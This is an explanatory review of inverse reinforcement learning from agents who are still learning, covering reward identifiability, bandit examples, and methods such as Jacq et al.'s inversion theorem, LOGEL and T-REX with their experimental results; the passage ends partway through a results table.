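# Inferring Rewards from Agents Who Are Still Learning

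## The problem of a demonstrator who has not finished learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent, such as a person, an animal or a program, wants from what it does. An IRL method takes a record of the agent's behaviour and looks for a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, that would explain the behaviour as an attempt to score well. Biologists have used IRL to study animals, and engineers use it where nobody can write down a good reward by hand. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys IRL alongside dynamic discrete choice, a related field in economics. The largest application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to learn which routes travellers prefer.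 The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

Nearly all of this work assumes that the agent already acts about as well as it can. A commuter may come close to that after ten years, but in her first month in the city, her detours reflect what she has yet to find out more than what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) gives the example of a film recommendation system that has to infer a viewer's tastes while she is still trying out genres and has not yet discovered that she enjoys thrillers most.

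### States, actions and values

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state $s$, chooses an action $a$, receives a reward $R(s,a)$ and moves to a new state $s'$, with probabilities that depend on $s$ and $a$. The agent's policy $\pi$ is its rule for choosing, written as a probability for each action in each state. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now has weight $\gamma^t$. The action value, or Q-value, of an action is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and carries on from there. If it carries on in the best possible way, the value satisfies

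$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big].$$

Suppose the viewer has a free evening and can watch a comedy, worth 2 to her, which ends the evening. Or she can watch the pilot of a two-part thriller, worth 1, which puts her in a new state, halfway through the story. From there she can watch the finale, worth 4, or switch off, worth 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the comedy has a Q-value of 2 and the pilot $1 + 0.9 \times 4 = 4.6$. An optimal policy takes only actions with the highest Q-value, so an optimal viewer starts the thriller, although the comedy gives a higher immediate reward.

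IRL runs this calculation backwards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes an observer who sees a policy that an agent has computed from an unknown reward function, and who tries to recover a reward as close as possible to the true one. The inference depends on how the agent computed the policy, so the observer needs a behavioural model. This is an assumption about how the agent turns rewards into actions, and two such assumptions are by far the most common.

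One is that the agent is optimal. The other, which allows for mistakes, is that the agent is Boltzmann-rational:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a'))}.$$

Here $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches optimal play. The viewer starts the thriller on about 93 percent of evenings when $\beta = 1$ and on about 79 percent when $\beta = 0.5$. A closely related model, maximum causal entropy, adds a bonus for randomness to the agent's objective and leads to a formula of the same shape. The values inside the formula are the true optimal ones. A Boltzmann-rational agent makes mistakes, but their probabilities depend on what the options are really worth, so using the model means assuming that the agent has knowledge a beginner lacks.

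### Why even an expert leaves the reward open

Even unlimited data from an optimal agent does not let IRL single out the agent's reward function. If the reward is zero everywhere, for example, every policy earns the same and is therefore optimal, so the zero reward fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, treated this degeneracy as a key issue. They suggested choosing, among the rewards that fit, one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. This is a sensible way to break ties, but it does not guarantee that the chosen reward is the agent's own.

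Ruling out the zero reward does not help much, because of reward shaping. Attach an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, a potential, to each state, and whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$ add

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to its reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that this never changes which policy is optimal. What the agent gains on entering a state with high potential, it pays back on leaving.

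In the viewer's evening, let the halfway state have potential 3 and every other state 0. The pilot's reward rises by $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$, to 3.7. The finale's reward drops by 3, to 1, and the reward for switching off drops to −3. The Q-value of the pilot is now $3.7 + 0.9 \times 1 = 4.6$, as before, and the finale still beats switching off by 4. So a viewer who sits through pilots for the sake of finales behaves like one who loves pilots and finds finales mildly pleasant. Their behavior differs only when circumstances change. If the service cancels the series after the pilot, a viewer with the original tastes chooses the comedy (2 against 1), while one with the shaped reward still watches the pilot (3.7 against 2).

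Noisy behaviour somewhat narrows the set of rewards that fit. If every reward is doubled, an optimal viewer's choices stay the same, but a Boltzmann-rational viewer with $\beta = 1$ goes from choosing her preferred option 93 percent of the time to over 99 percent. An observer who knows $\beta$ can therefore infer the strength of her preferences as well as their order. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes of reward preserve which kinds of behaviour. More of these changes preserve optimal policies than Boltzmann-rational ones. Shaping, though, preserves both, because it shifts all the Q-values in a state by the same amount and the Boltzmann formula depends only on their differences.

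To identify a single reward function, economists usually fix the reward of one action in every state in advance, for instance by setting the value of leaving to zero. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous" because, if the fixed value is wrong, the model can still fit the observed behaviour perfectly but mispredict what the agent does in new conditions. Where possible, it is better to watch the same agent in two sufficiently different environments, which determines the reward up to a constant. Rawat and Rust also point out that anyone can fit any set of choice probabilities exactly by setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of its probability. This works as well for a novice as for an expert, so a close fit to a novice's choices is not evidence that the observer has found what the novice wants.

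### The viewer as a gambler

Researchers often study learning in a setting with a single state, called a bandit (from "one-armed bandit", the slot machine). The agent chooses repeatedly among options, or arms, whose average payoffs it does not know at the start. With only one state, the shaping term is the same constant for every arm, so the observer only has to find how far apart the arms' average payoffs are. The gap of an arm is the difference between the best arm's average payoff and its own.

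Let the genres be the arms, and suppose the viewer's average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.8 for thrillers, 0.5 for comedies and 0.4 for dramas. The gaps are then 0.3 for comedies and 0.4 for dramas. She knows none of these numbers. Her first ten films are six comedies, three dramas and one thriller.

An observer who takes her tastes as settled, and her as Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 5$, can divide one choice probability by another and solve for the difference in reward:

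$$R(\text{comedy}) - R(\text{thriller}) = \tfrac{1}{5}\ln\tfrac{6}{1} \approx 0.36.$$

The true difference is −0.3, so the estimate has the wrong sign. A recommender that acts on it will fill her screen with comedies and may well delay her discovery that she prefers thrillers, which would have corrected the estimate. Suppose she goes on to watch thirty more films, of which 27 are thrillers, two are comedies and one is a drama. Her totals are then 28 thrillers, eight comedies and four dramas, and the same calculation puts thrillers ahead of comedies by 0.25, close to the true 0.3. The estimate improved because the viewer learned and her later choices outnumber her early ones, not because the observer's method changed.

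Regret is the payoff she lost by not choosing the best arm from the start. In expectation, it equals the sum, over all arms, of the gap times the number of times she chose that arm. After ten films her regret is $6 \times 0.3 + 3 \times 0.4 = 3.0$, or 0.3 per film. After forty it is 4.0, or 0.1 per film. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round goes to zero over time. This definition is deliberately loose. It requires bad choices to become rare but doesn't specify which ones the learner makes, when, or why.

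Some bad choices are unavoidable, because the viewer can find out how much she values a genre only by watching it. Exploration means taking an action that does not currently look best in order to learn about it, while exploitation means taking the action that does look best. Much of bandit theory concerns how to balance the two. They look alike to an observer, who sees that the viewer chose a comedy but cannot tell whether she chose it because she likes comedies or because she was curious about them.

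### Russell's question

The idea of watching an agent while it learns is as old as IRL. Russell (1998) introduced the problem to AI researchers in a short paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and asked there whether one could determine a reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning". Two years later, Ng and Russell started from observed, optimal behaviour, and most of the field followed them.

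*Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) went back to the 1998 wording and gave a reason for optimism about inferring rewards from a learner. An expert at a bandit pulls the best arm every time, so the observer learns that the other arms are worse but not how much worse. In the extreme case, if a viewer watches only thrillers from the first night, her choices fit a mild preference, an overwhelming one, or indifference between genres. A learner has to try the alternatives, and how soon she gives one up is some evidence of how bad it was. On this view, an observer who understands how a learner's mistakes come about can learn from them, even though they mislead a naive observer.

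One obstacle survives the change of viewpoint, and it comes from a result about training machines. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning by trial and error, the agent keeps an estimate of each Q-value and after every step moves it a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards what it has just experienced:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big].$$

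Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two such learners. One receives shaped rewards, and the other receives the plain rewards but starts with the potential $\Phi(s)$ added to its Q-value estimates. He proved by induction that, given the same experiences, both make identical updates at every step. If they choose actions based on the differences between Q-values, as nearly all learners in the field do, their action probabilities are also identical at every step.

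In the two-part thriller example, an observer who watches the viewer's entire learning process still can't tell whether she loves pilots or merely started with high hopes for whatever follows a pilot. To distinguish the two, the observer has to know something about her initial expectations or see her in a second environment. In a bandit, the only ambiguity left is the harmless constant, which is part of why the most encouraging results concern bandits.

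### Three ways to fall short

So far, we have assumed that the viewer is getting closer to the truth. A viewing record full of comedies can also have other causes, and how we should interpret it depends on the cause.

She may still be learning. If so, her choices will drift towards thrillers without anyone's help, and an observer who waits will see it happen.

Her exploration may instead have stalled. Suppose the only thriller she watched was a poor one, which she enjoyed at 0.2, and she gave up on the genre. Since she watches no more thrillers, nothing corrects her estimate, and her choices will look the same over the next forty films or the next four hundred. Q-learning can get stuck in the same way. Rawat and Rust note that the guarantee of convergence requires the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often, and a learner who always takes what currently looks best does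 not do that. The common fix is to make the learner choose at random a small fraction of the time, which people may or may not do.

Or she may have settled. She has come to regard the 0.5 she gets from comedies as good enough and does not want to look further, even if she half suspects that something better exists. The payoff an agent treats as good enough is its aspiration level. This level can change with the payoffs the agent has received, so a long run of mediocre films can lower hers. More information about thrillers may then not be enough to change her habits. If a friend lent her a good thriller, she might not watch it, whereas a viewer who had only stalled would probably start watching thrillers.

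The Boltzmann formula describes none of these cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that Boltzmann rationality models an agent that cannot fully optimise, and does not in itself model learning or exploration. It could stand in for exploration only if $\beta$ grew over time. An observer who fits a constant $\beta$ to any of the three viewers will treat her ignorance, bad luck or modest expectations as noise around her true preferences, and will conclude that she likes comedies best.

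### What a learner's behaviour might reveal

Researchers have given several answers, not all of them compatible. The most ambitious is that behaviour during learning reveals the reward function itself, because each change in the policy is a step towards higher reward and the direction of the step shows what the learner is optimising. Ramponi and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) build on this idea. Guo and colleagues hold that, in bandits at least, the pattern of exploration reveals the size of preferences. A more guarded answer is that choices reveal only what the learner currently believes about her options, which may differ from what they would give her. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer who knows only that the learner is no-regret can be sure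 of identifying only her favourite action, while one who knows that her choices converge to the Boltzmann formula can recover how much she values the rest.

Much of the disagreement is about how much the observer may assume about the learning rule. The stronger results require the observer to know it fairly well, sometimes down to the size of the learner's steps, and it is unclear how much error they can tolerate. Work on ordinary IRL gives reason for concern, since Skalse and Abate show that even a mild mistake about the agent's discount factor, or about how its actions change the world, can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. Researchers also disagree about whether a learner's mistakes are useful, or whether an observer does better to let people practise first and start recording afterwards. Both disputes depend on whether the learner ever learns to act well. The guarantees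 for no-regret and Boltzmann learners assume that she eventually does, but the viewer who gave up on thrillers after one bad film does not.

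## Recovering the reward from how the policy changes

Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, based a method on the idea that each change in a learner's policy shows what the learner is optimising. They imagine Bob, who speaks only French, watching Alice's grandfather teach her a board game in Japanese. Nobody can tell Bob the rules, but he sees Alice's play improve from game to game. If he can infer the goal from how her play changes, he may end up playing better than either of them, which he could not do by copying them.

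To recover the reward, the observer solves an equation that relates it to the old and new policies. Each method below uses a different equation, based on a different assumption about how the learner learns.

### One improvement step

The textbook way to improve a policy is greedy. The agent works out how much reward it would get by taking each action once and then following its old policy, and it switches to the action that gives the most. Such an agent never tries anything else, so greedy improvement is a poor model of a learner who still explores. Jacq and colleagues use a softer version, in which the learner maximises its reward plus $\alpha$ times the entropy of its policy, $-\sum_a \pi(a|s)\ln \pi(a|s)$. Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely, so a larger $\alpha$ makes the learner's policy more random.

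Let $Q^{\pi_1}(s,a)$ be the discounted total of rewards and entropy bonuses that the learner can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its old policy $\pi_1$. A soft policy improvement replaces $\pi_1$ with

$$\pi_2(a|s) = \frac{\exp\!\big(Q^{\pi_1}(s,a)/\alpha\big)}{Z(s)},$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. This looks like the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1/\alpha$, but the values inside it belong to the learner's old policy and may be far from the optimal ones.

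Solving for the reward takes two steps. Taking logarithms gives

$$\alpha \ln \pi_2(a|s) = Q^{\pi_1}(s,a) - \alpha \ln Z(s).$$

The last term depends only on the state. Jacq and colleagues prove that shifting all the soft Q-values in a state by the same amount is equivalent to shaping the reward, so $\alpha \ln \pi_2$ is itself the soft Q-function of $\pi_1$ for some shaped version $\bar r$ of the true reward. Every soft Q-function satisfies

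$$Q^{\pi_1}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q^{\pi_1}(s',a') - \alpha \ln \pi_1(a'|s')\big],$$

with $a'$ drawn from $\pi_1$. Putting $\alpha \ln \pi_2$ in place of $Q^{\pi_1}$ and rearranging gives the inversion theorem:

$$\bar r(s,a) = \alpha \ln \pi_2(a|s) + \alpha\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1(\cdot|s')\,\|\,\pi_2(\cdot|s'))\big].$$

The KL divergence in the second term is the average of $\ln(\pi_1/\pi_2)$ under the old policy. It is zero where the learner has not changed its behaviour and grows with the size of the change.

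Suppose there is only one state and two actions, $\alpha$ is 0.3, and the new policy takes the first action with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. Both actions lead back to the same state, so the KL term is the same for both and cancels. The first action's reward is higher by $0.3 \ln(0.9/0.1) = 0.3 \ln 9 \approx 0.66$.

The KL term matters when actions lead to different states. Suppose again that the viewer can watch a comedy worth 2 or a pilot worth 1, and that after the pilot she can watch a finale worth 4 or switch off for 0. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 1$, and let her start by choosing between the options with equal probability at both points. After the pilot, her expected reward is 2, plus an entropy bonus of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so the pilot has a soft value of $1 + 0.9 \times 2.69 = 3.42$, compared with 2 for the comedy. After one policy improvement, she picks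 the pilot 81 percent of the time and, once she has watched it, the finale 98 percent of the time.

An observer who took her to be Boltzmann-rational would turn the 81 percent into a difference in value of 1.42. The true difference between the best evening with the pilot and the comedy is 2.6. The theorem assigns 0.98 to the pilot, −1.64 to the comedy, −0.02 to the finale and −4.02 to switching off. Under these numbers, the thriller evening is worth $0.98 + 0.9 \times (-0.02) = 0.96$, which beats the comedy by exactly 2.6. Most of the correction comes from the KL term. She has just become much more likely to watch finales, which makes pilots more valuable than her present choice between pilots and comedies reflects. (The four numbers are still only a shaped version of her tastes.)

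An observer can therefore see further ahead than the learner, but only because the model assumes the learner already knows a lot. In the one-state example, the old policy dropped out entirely. A soft improver in a bandit reaches its final policy in one step, because the model assumes it knows the average payoff of every arm. When applied to the viewer's first ten films with $\alpha = 0.2$, the theorem wrongly favours comedies by the same 0.36 as the Boltzmann formula. The theorem fits someone who knows how much reward her current habits bring but has not yet worked out how to do better. It fits a viewer who has yet to find out what thrillers are like only if she has already estimated their value well.

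### From recorded behaviour to a reward

The theorem requires two exact policies, but an observer has only a record of states and actions. Jacq and colleagues therefore split the record into batches, one for each policy the learner went through, and fit a policy to each batch by maximum likelihood. They add a small entropy term to keep the fitted policies from becoming too deterministic. They then estimate the KL divergence between each policy and the next, and use it to compute a reward $\bar r_k$ for each improvement $k$.

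These rewards will not agree, since each comes with its own shaping. The algorithm looks for one reward $r_\phi$ that fits them all by giving every improvement a potential $f_k$ of its own and minimising

$$\sum_k \sum_{(s,a,s')} \Big(\bar r_k(s,a,s') - r_\phi(s,a) - f_k(s) + \gamma f_k(s')\Big)^2.$$

In large environments, starting this search from scratch led to rewards that did not carry over to unfamiliar states. Jacq and colleagues solved the problem by starting from the logarithm of a policy fitted to the learner's last batch. The reward therefore begins as an imitation of the learner's latest behaviour, which may account for some of its quality.

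They first checked the theorem on a small grid, where an agent moves around collecting rewards and penalties. With exact policies and the correct $\alpha$, a learner that moved at random scored −19.7, then 0.72 after one soft improvement. An agent trained on the reward recovered from that one improvement scored 5.68, the highest possible score.

In a harder test, the observer had only 1,000 state-action pairs per improvement and a wrong model of the learner. The observer always assumed soft policy improvement with $\alpha = 0.7$, but the true value was 0.3, and three of the four learners used a different algorithm.

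| How the learner learned | Observer's score | Learner's best score | Improvements observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy iteration | 4.68 ± 0.24 | 4.18 | 3 |
| Soft value iteration | 4.73 ± 0.61 | 3.59 | 20 |
| Q-learning | 3.65 ± 0.78 | 3.99 ± 0.88 | 50 |
| Random improvements | 3.95 ± 0.49 | 1.76 ± 2.64 | 10 |

Using the wrong $\alpha$ changes the scale of the recovered reward but not the order of the options. Every term in the theorem has $\alpha$ as a factor, so using 0.7 in place of 0.3 multiplies the whole reward by 7/3. This matters to an observer who wants to measure how strong a preference is, because the estimated gap in the one-state example would be 1.54 instead of 0.66.

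Assuming the wrong algorithm is a more serious problem, and the table is only partly reassuring about it. The "random improvements" were mixtures of a uniform policy and the optimal one, so that learner was always partway to the optimal policy. Q-learning, which has to learn the value of each action by trial and error, is closest to a beginner. It is also the only case in which the observer scored below the learner, after watching 50 updates. The difference is smaller than the spread between runs, and Jacq and colleagues reasonably describe the observer as equalling or outperforming the learner. But there is no sign in this case that watching the learner improve allowed the observer to overtake it.

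Jacq and colleagues then tested simulated robots. The learners used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which collects a batch of experience with a fixed policy before each update, making it easier for an observer to tell successive policies apart. The observer saw between five and eleven of these policies, with 2,048 state-action pairs from each, and trained its own agent on the reward it recovered. Scores were scaled so that the first policy the observer saw scored 0 and the last scored 1. The observer's agent scored 1.54 on Reacher (a jointed arm), 1.40 on HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) and 1.53 on Ant (a four-legged walker), but −0.99 on Hopper (a one-legged robot), far worse than the first policy the observer saw.

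The three successes are real improvements on the learner, but the scale makes them look somewhat better than they are. The experimenters stopped observing well before the learners had finished, which left room for scores above 1, and the observer's agent started from a copy of the learner's last policy and then trained for two million steps. For the failure on Hopper, Jacq and colleagues suggest that the robot falls over so often early in training that lying on the ground looks rewarding to the observer, but they did not test this explanation. If it is right, observing any beginner could mislead in the same way, because beginners spend much of their time in situations they would rather avoid.

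### Learners that follow a gradient

Soft policy improvement makes the learner better at every step, but people do not learn like that. A tennis player who changes her grip, for example, may lose more matches for a month. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* raises this objection and drops the assumption of steady improvement. Its method, LOGEL, assumes instead that at every step the learner moves its policy parameters $\theta$ in the direction that increases its expected return fastest. A step that is too long can make performance worse, but the observer can still use it because it only needs the step's direction.

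This assumption holds for the tennis player if the new grip is a step towards better play, but not for a learner misled by experience, such as the viewer who gives up on thrillers after one bad film. She moves away from what would serve her best, and LOGEL would treat that change as evidence that thrillers are bad. Ramponi and colleagues cite a review of human reinforcement learning to support their assumption, but all their experiments use artificial learners.

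The method also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s,a) = \omega^\top \phi(s,a)$. For a film, the features might be its genre and its length. Let $\psi(\theta)$ be the discounted amount of each feature that a policy with parameters $\theta$ can expect to collect. The expected return is then $\omega^\top\psi(\theta)$, and a learner with learning rate $\alpha_t$ (a step size, unrelated to the $\alpha$ above) moves by

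$$\Delta_t = \theta_{t+1} - \theta_t = \alpha_t \nabla\psi_t\, \omega,$$

where $\nabla\psi_t$ is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the parameters. The weights enter linearly, so finding them is an ordinary least-squares problem, and when the matrix to be inverted has full rank the solution is

$$\hat\omega = \Big(\sum_t \alpha_t^2\, \nabla\psi_t^\top \nabla\psi_t\Big)^{-1} \sum_t \alpha_t\, \nabla\psi_t^\top \Delta_t.$$

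In a one-parameter example, the viewer chooses between a thriller and a comedy, and picks the thriller with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The only feature is whether the film is a thriller, so its weight $\omega$ is how much more reward she gets from a thriller than from a comedy. The derivative of $p$ with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when she is undecided ($\theta = 0$). If her learning rate is 0.1 and $\theta$ moves from 0 to 0.05, then $\omega = 0.05/(0.1 \times 0.25) = 2$.

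If her tastes stay the same and she keeps learning until she picks thrillers 99 percent of the time, the derivative shrinks to 0.0099 and her next step is only 0.002. An error of 0.01 in measuring a step now shifts the inferred weight by 10, compared with 0.4 at the beginning. Once her policy stops changing, any weight is consistent with what the observer sees. The least-squares formula accounts for this by giving more influence to steps taken where the derivatives are large. Here those are the early steps, so an observer who starts late has only the less informative ones to work with.

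The calculation also relied on knowing the learning rate. A step of 0.05 fits a weight of 2 with a rate of 0.1, and it fits a weight of 20 with a rate of 0.01 equally well. When the observer does not know the rates, LOGEL alternates between two calculations. It fixes the weights and finds the best rate for each step,

$$\hat\alpha_t = \max\!\left(\epsilon,\ \frac{(\nabla\psi_t\,\omega)^\top \Delta_t}{\|\nabla\psi_t\,\omega\|^2}\right),$$

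and then fixes the rates and solves for the weights, until neither changes. The small positive number $\epsilon$ rules out the possibility that the learner is walking downhill. But nothing in the data prevents the observer from multiplying all the weights by ten and dividing all the rates by ten. Only the proportions between the weights come out, and Ramponi and colleagues accordingly normalise both sets of weights before comparing them. In the example with a single feature there are no proportions, and all that remains is that she prefers thrillers. The observer cannot escape by inferring the learning rule along with the reward, since in general behaviour does not determine both.

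### How well the weights come out

Ramponi and colleagues bound the error for an observer who sees the policy parameters exactly but has to estimate the derivatives from recorded trajectories. With high probability,

$$\|\omega - \hat\omega\|_2 \le O\!\left(\frac{M}{\lambda}\sqrt{\frac{dq\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log dq}{m}} + \sqrt{dq}\right)\right).$$

Here $d$ is the number of policy parameters, $q$ the number of reward features, $n$ the number of trajectories per policy and $m$ the number of learning steps. $M$ bounds the derivatives, $\delta$ sets the chance of failure, and $\lambda$ is a lower limit on how much information the estimated derivatives carry about every combination of features. Near convergence $\lambda$ is small and the bound becomes loose, as in the viewer's case. Watching more steps shrinks the first term in the brackets but not the second, so when there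 are few trajectories per policy, a bias remains that only more trajectories per policy can remove.

In a grid world with five kinds of square, this bias seemed to do no harm. With enough trajectories, the observer could recover the weights from a single learning step, and with only five short trajectories per policy, it needed a handful of steps. Ramponi and colleagues concluded that the permanent part of the bound did not affect the result. In the published reviews from NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer asked why, if so, the error in the weights had not fallen to zero.

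The next test hid the policy parameters and varied the learning algorithm. LOGEL recovered useful weights from a policy-gradient learner, which fits its assumption about the learning rule, and also from Q-learning, soft policy iteration and soft value iteration, which do not. The method of Jacq and colleagues failed on the policy-gradient learner and needed more steps than LOGEL on two of the others. LOGEL therefore tolerates some errors about the learning rule, at least in a small world where the observer has the right features. All four learners were moving toward the optimum, so the test does not show how LOGEL performs on a learner that is not.

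The comparison on simulated robots is harder to interpret. LOGEL found a good reward for Hopper, where the older method again failed. On Reacher both methods worked, but agents learned more slowly from LOGEL's reward. The NeurIPS reviewers pointed out that LOGEL was given very informative features. For Hopper these were the distance moved in one step and the effort spent, which nearly describe the task, whereas the older method had to build its reward from scratch with a neural network. This advantage alone could explain the difference. Two reviewers were also puzzled that on Hopper an agent trained on LOGEL's reward did better than the learner trained on the true one. Another noted that a high score shows only that the inferred reward is good to train on, not that it matches the learner's own.

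In a preliminary driving experiment in the longer version of *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, a simulated car learned to join a busy road by adjusting the settings of its driving rules. LOGEL estimated the reward weights from ten of the car's updates. After normalisation, the true weights were 0.998 for crashes and 0.0017 for time, and LOGEL recovered 0.942 and 0.040. Ramponi and colleagues call the two sets of weights quite similar, and both do give crashes the most weight. But a crash counts about 590 times as much as a unit of time in the true reward, and only about 24 times as much in the recovered one. A car that optimised the recovered weights would therefore accept a much higher risk of crashing to save the same amount of time.

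### When each policy leaves only a few choices

LOGEL has to estimate the learner's parameters from her choices before it can measure a step, and this takes a lot of data. If the undecided viewer makes 1,000 choices with a fixed policy, an observer can estimate $\theta$ with a standard error of about 0.06, which is larger than the 0.05 step to be measured. To measure that step to within a tenth of its size, the observer would need about 320,000 choices before it and as many after it. Following the learner over many steps helps, because the movements add up while the measurement error does not. But real learners seldom keep their policy fixed for long, and if a person changes her mind after every film, the observer sees only one choice from each policy.

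Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, deal with this by pooling. If the learner takes small steps, then policies close together in time are nearly the same, and the observer can treat a bundle of $B$ consecutive trajectories as if they came from one policy. Larger bundles contain more data but mix policies that differ more. For trajectories of length $T$ and a limit $\epsilon$ on how much the policy changes from one trajectory to the next, the expected squared error of the estimated policy is at most

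$$\frac{4}{BT}\ln\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta} + 2\big[(B-1)\epsilon\big]^2 + \frac{4\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(B-1)\,\epsilon,$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration. The first term falls as $B$ grows and the other two rise, so there is a best bundle size in between.

The bound is very loose in practice. In the experiment, $\gamma$ was 0.999 and $B$ was 15, which makes the last term about 56,000 times $\epsilon$. The squared error cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if successive policies differ by less than about 0.00002. The proof also treats the policies in a bundle as independent, although each depends on the one before.

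The experiment went better than the bound would suggest. A learner crossed a 7-by-7 grid towards a goal worth 20, over squares with penalties of 2 to 5. The observer knew the learning rate. It represented the reward with a neural network, so it did not need hand-picked features. An agent trained on the inferred reward earned 57.8 on average, compared with 57.5 for the learner. From only the first 750 of the learner's 5,000 episodes, the observer could infer the rough shape of the reward, though its estimates were least certain for squares the learner seldom visited.

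Sivakumar and colleagues also tested an observer that assumed the wrong network architecture for the learner's policy. The learner's network had 16 hidden units. The result barely changed when the observer assumed 8 or 24 units, but it fell to 46.9 with 32 units and to 52.2 with an extra layer. A NeurIPS reviewer had raised a related worry about LOGEL. Networks with quite different parameters can behave identically, so the distance between two fitted networks need not correspond to any step the learner took. Sivakumar and colleagues reduce this problem by starting each fit from the previous one and comparing only the last layer. The problem is harder with a human learner, because nobody knows what her parameters are.

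### Many learners, or no learning rule

Another approach needs neither bundles nor reward features, but the observer must be able to watch several learners climb the same reward surface from different starting points. In *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (Krishnamurthy and Yin, 2020), the observer simulates a particle moving over this surface. The learners' noisy gradients push the particle uphill, with most weight on gradients measured near it, and added random noise keeps it from settling on a peak. In the long run, the time it spends at each point $\theta$ is proportional to $\exp(R(\theta))$, so the logarithm of that time gives the reward there, up to a constant.

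*Finite-Sample Bounds for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Passive Langevin Dynamics* (2023) added guarantees for a limited number of observations, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) continues the approach. Its observer tracks the reward in real time and cannot ask a learner to try a particular point, which suits settings where the learner is an adversary. The method recovers $R(\theta)$, the worth of each whole policy, rather than a reward for each state and action. It also requires the observer to see $\theta$, which may be possible when the learner is software, but a film viewer has no such numbers to observe.

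All these methods assume a formula for how the learner updates her policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the no-regret property cannot replace this assumption, using only the example of a learner who always makes the same choice. She may strongly prefer that option or be indifferent, and the observer cannot tell which because her policy never changes.

Their positive result avoids the need for a step formula in another way. It assumes that at each moment the learner chooses by the Boltzmann formula, with a known $\beta$, from her current estimates, and that these estimates approach the truth. The observer ignores the order of her choices and works backwards through the formula from how often she made each one, as in the example of the forty films. If the learner's errors add up to no more than about $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, the observer's average error shrinks at nearly the rate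 $1/\sqrt{T}$. This observer has to wait until the learner's later choices outweigh her early mistakes, whereas an observer with the right step formula can learn the reward from a few early changes.

### Ranking demonstrations by time

It is possible to use the order of a learner's behaviour without any formula for her steps, by assuming only that what she does later is better than what she did earlier. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, tried this with a method called T-REX, which they had designed for demonstrations that somebody has ranked from worst to best. A neural network assigns a reward to each state, and adding these up along a trajectory $\tau$ gives its predicted return $\hat J(\tau)$. The network then learns to make the ranking likely under

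$$P(\tau_j \text{ is better than } \tau_i) = \frac{\exp \hat J(\tau_j)}{\exp \hat J(\tau_i) + \exp \hat J(\tau_j)}.$$

For the viewer's forty films, the ranking puts her last thirty (27 thrillers, two comedies and a drama) above her first ten (six comedies, three dramas and a thriller). If the network compares averages per film, this means a thriller must be worth more than a mixture of two-thirds comedy and one-third drama. That is correct, and it avoids the error of the observer who looked only at the first ten films. But it does not settle whether she prefers comedies to dramas. It also does not reliably determine the size of any preference, because once a reward ranks every pair correctly, doubling it improves the fit.

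Brown and colleagues recorded PPO learners on three of the simulated robots and ranked the recordings either by true return or by when the learner produced them. They then trained new agents on the inferred rewards plus the standard effort penalty, which produced no forward movement on its own. The table gives the distance travelled. Later stages contain better demonstrations.

| Robot and stage | Best demonstration | Agent, true ranking | Agent, ranking by time |
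|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| Hopper 3 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 |
| Ant 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Ant 2 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

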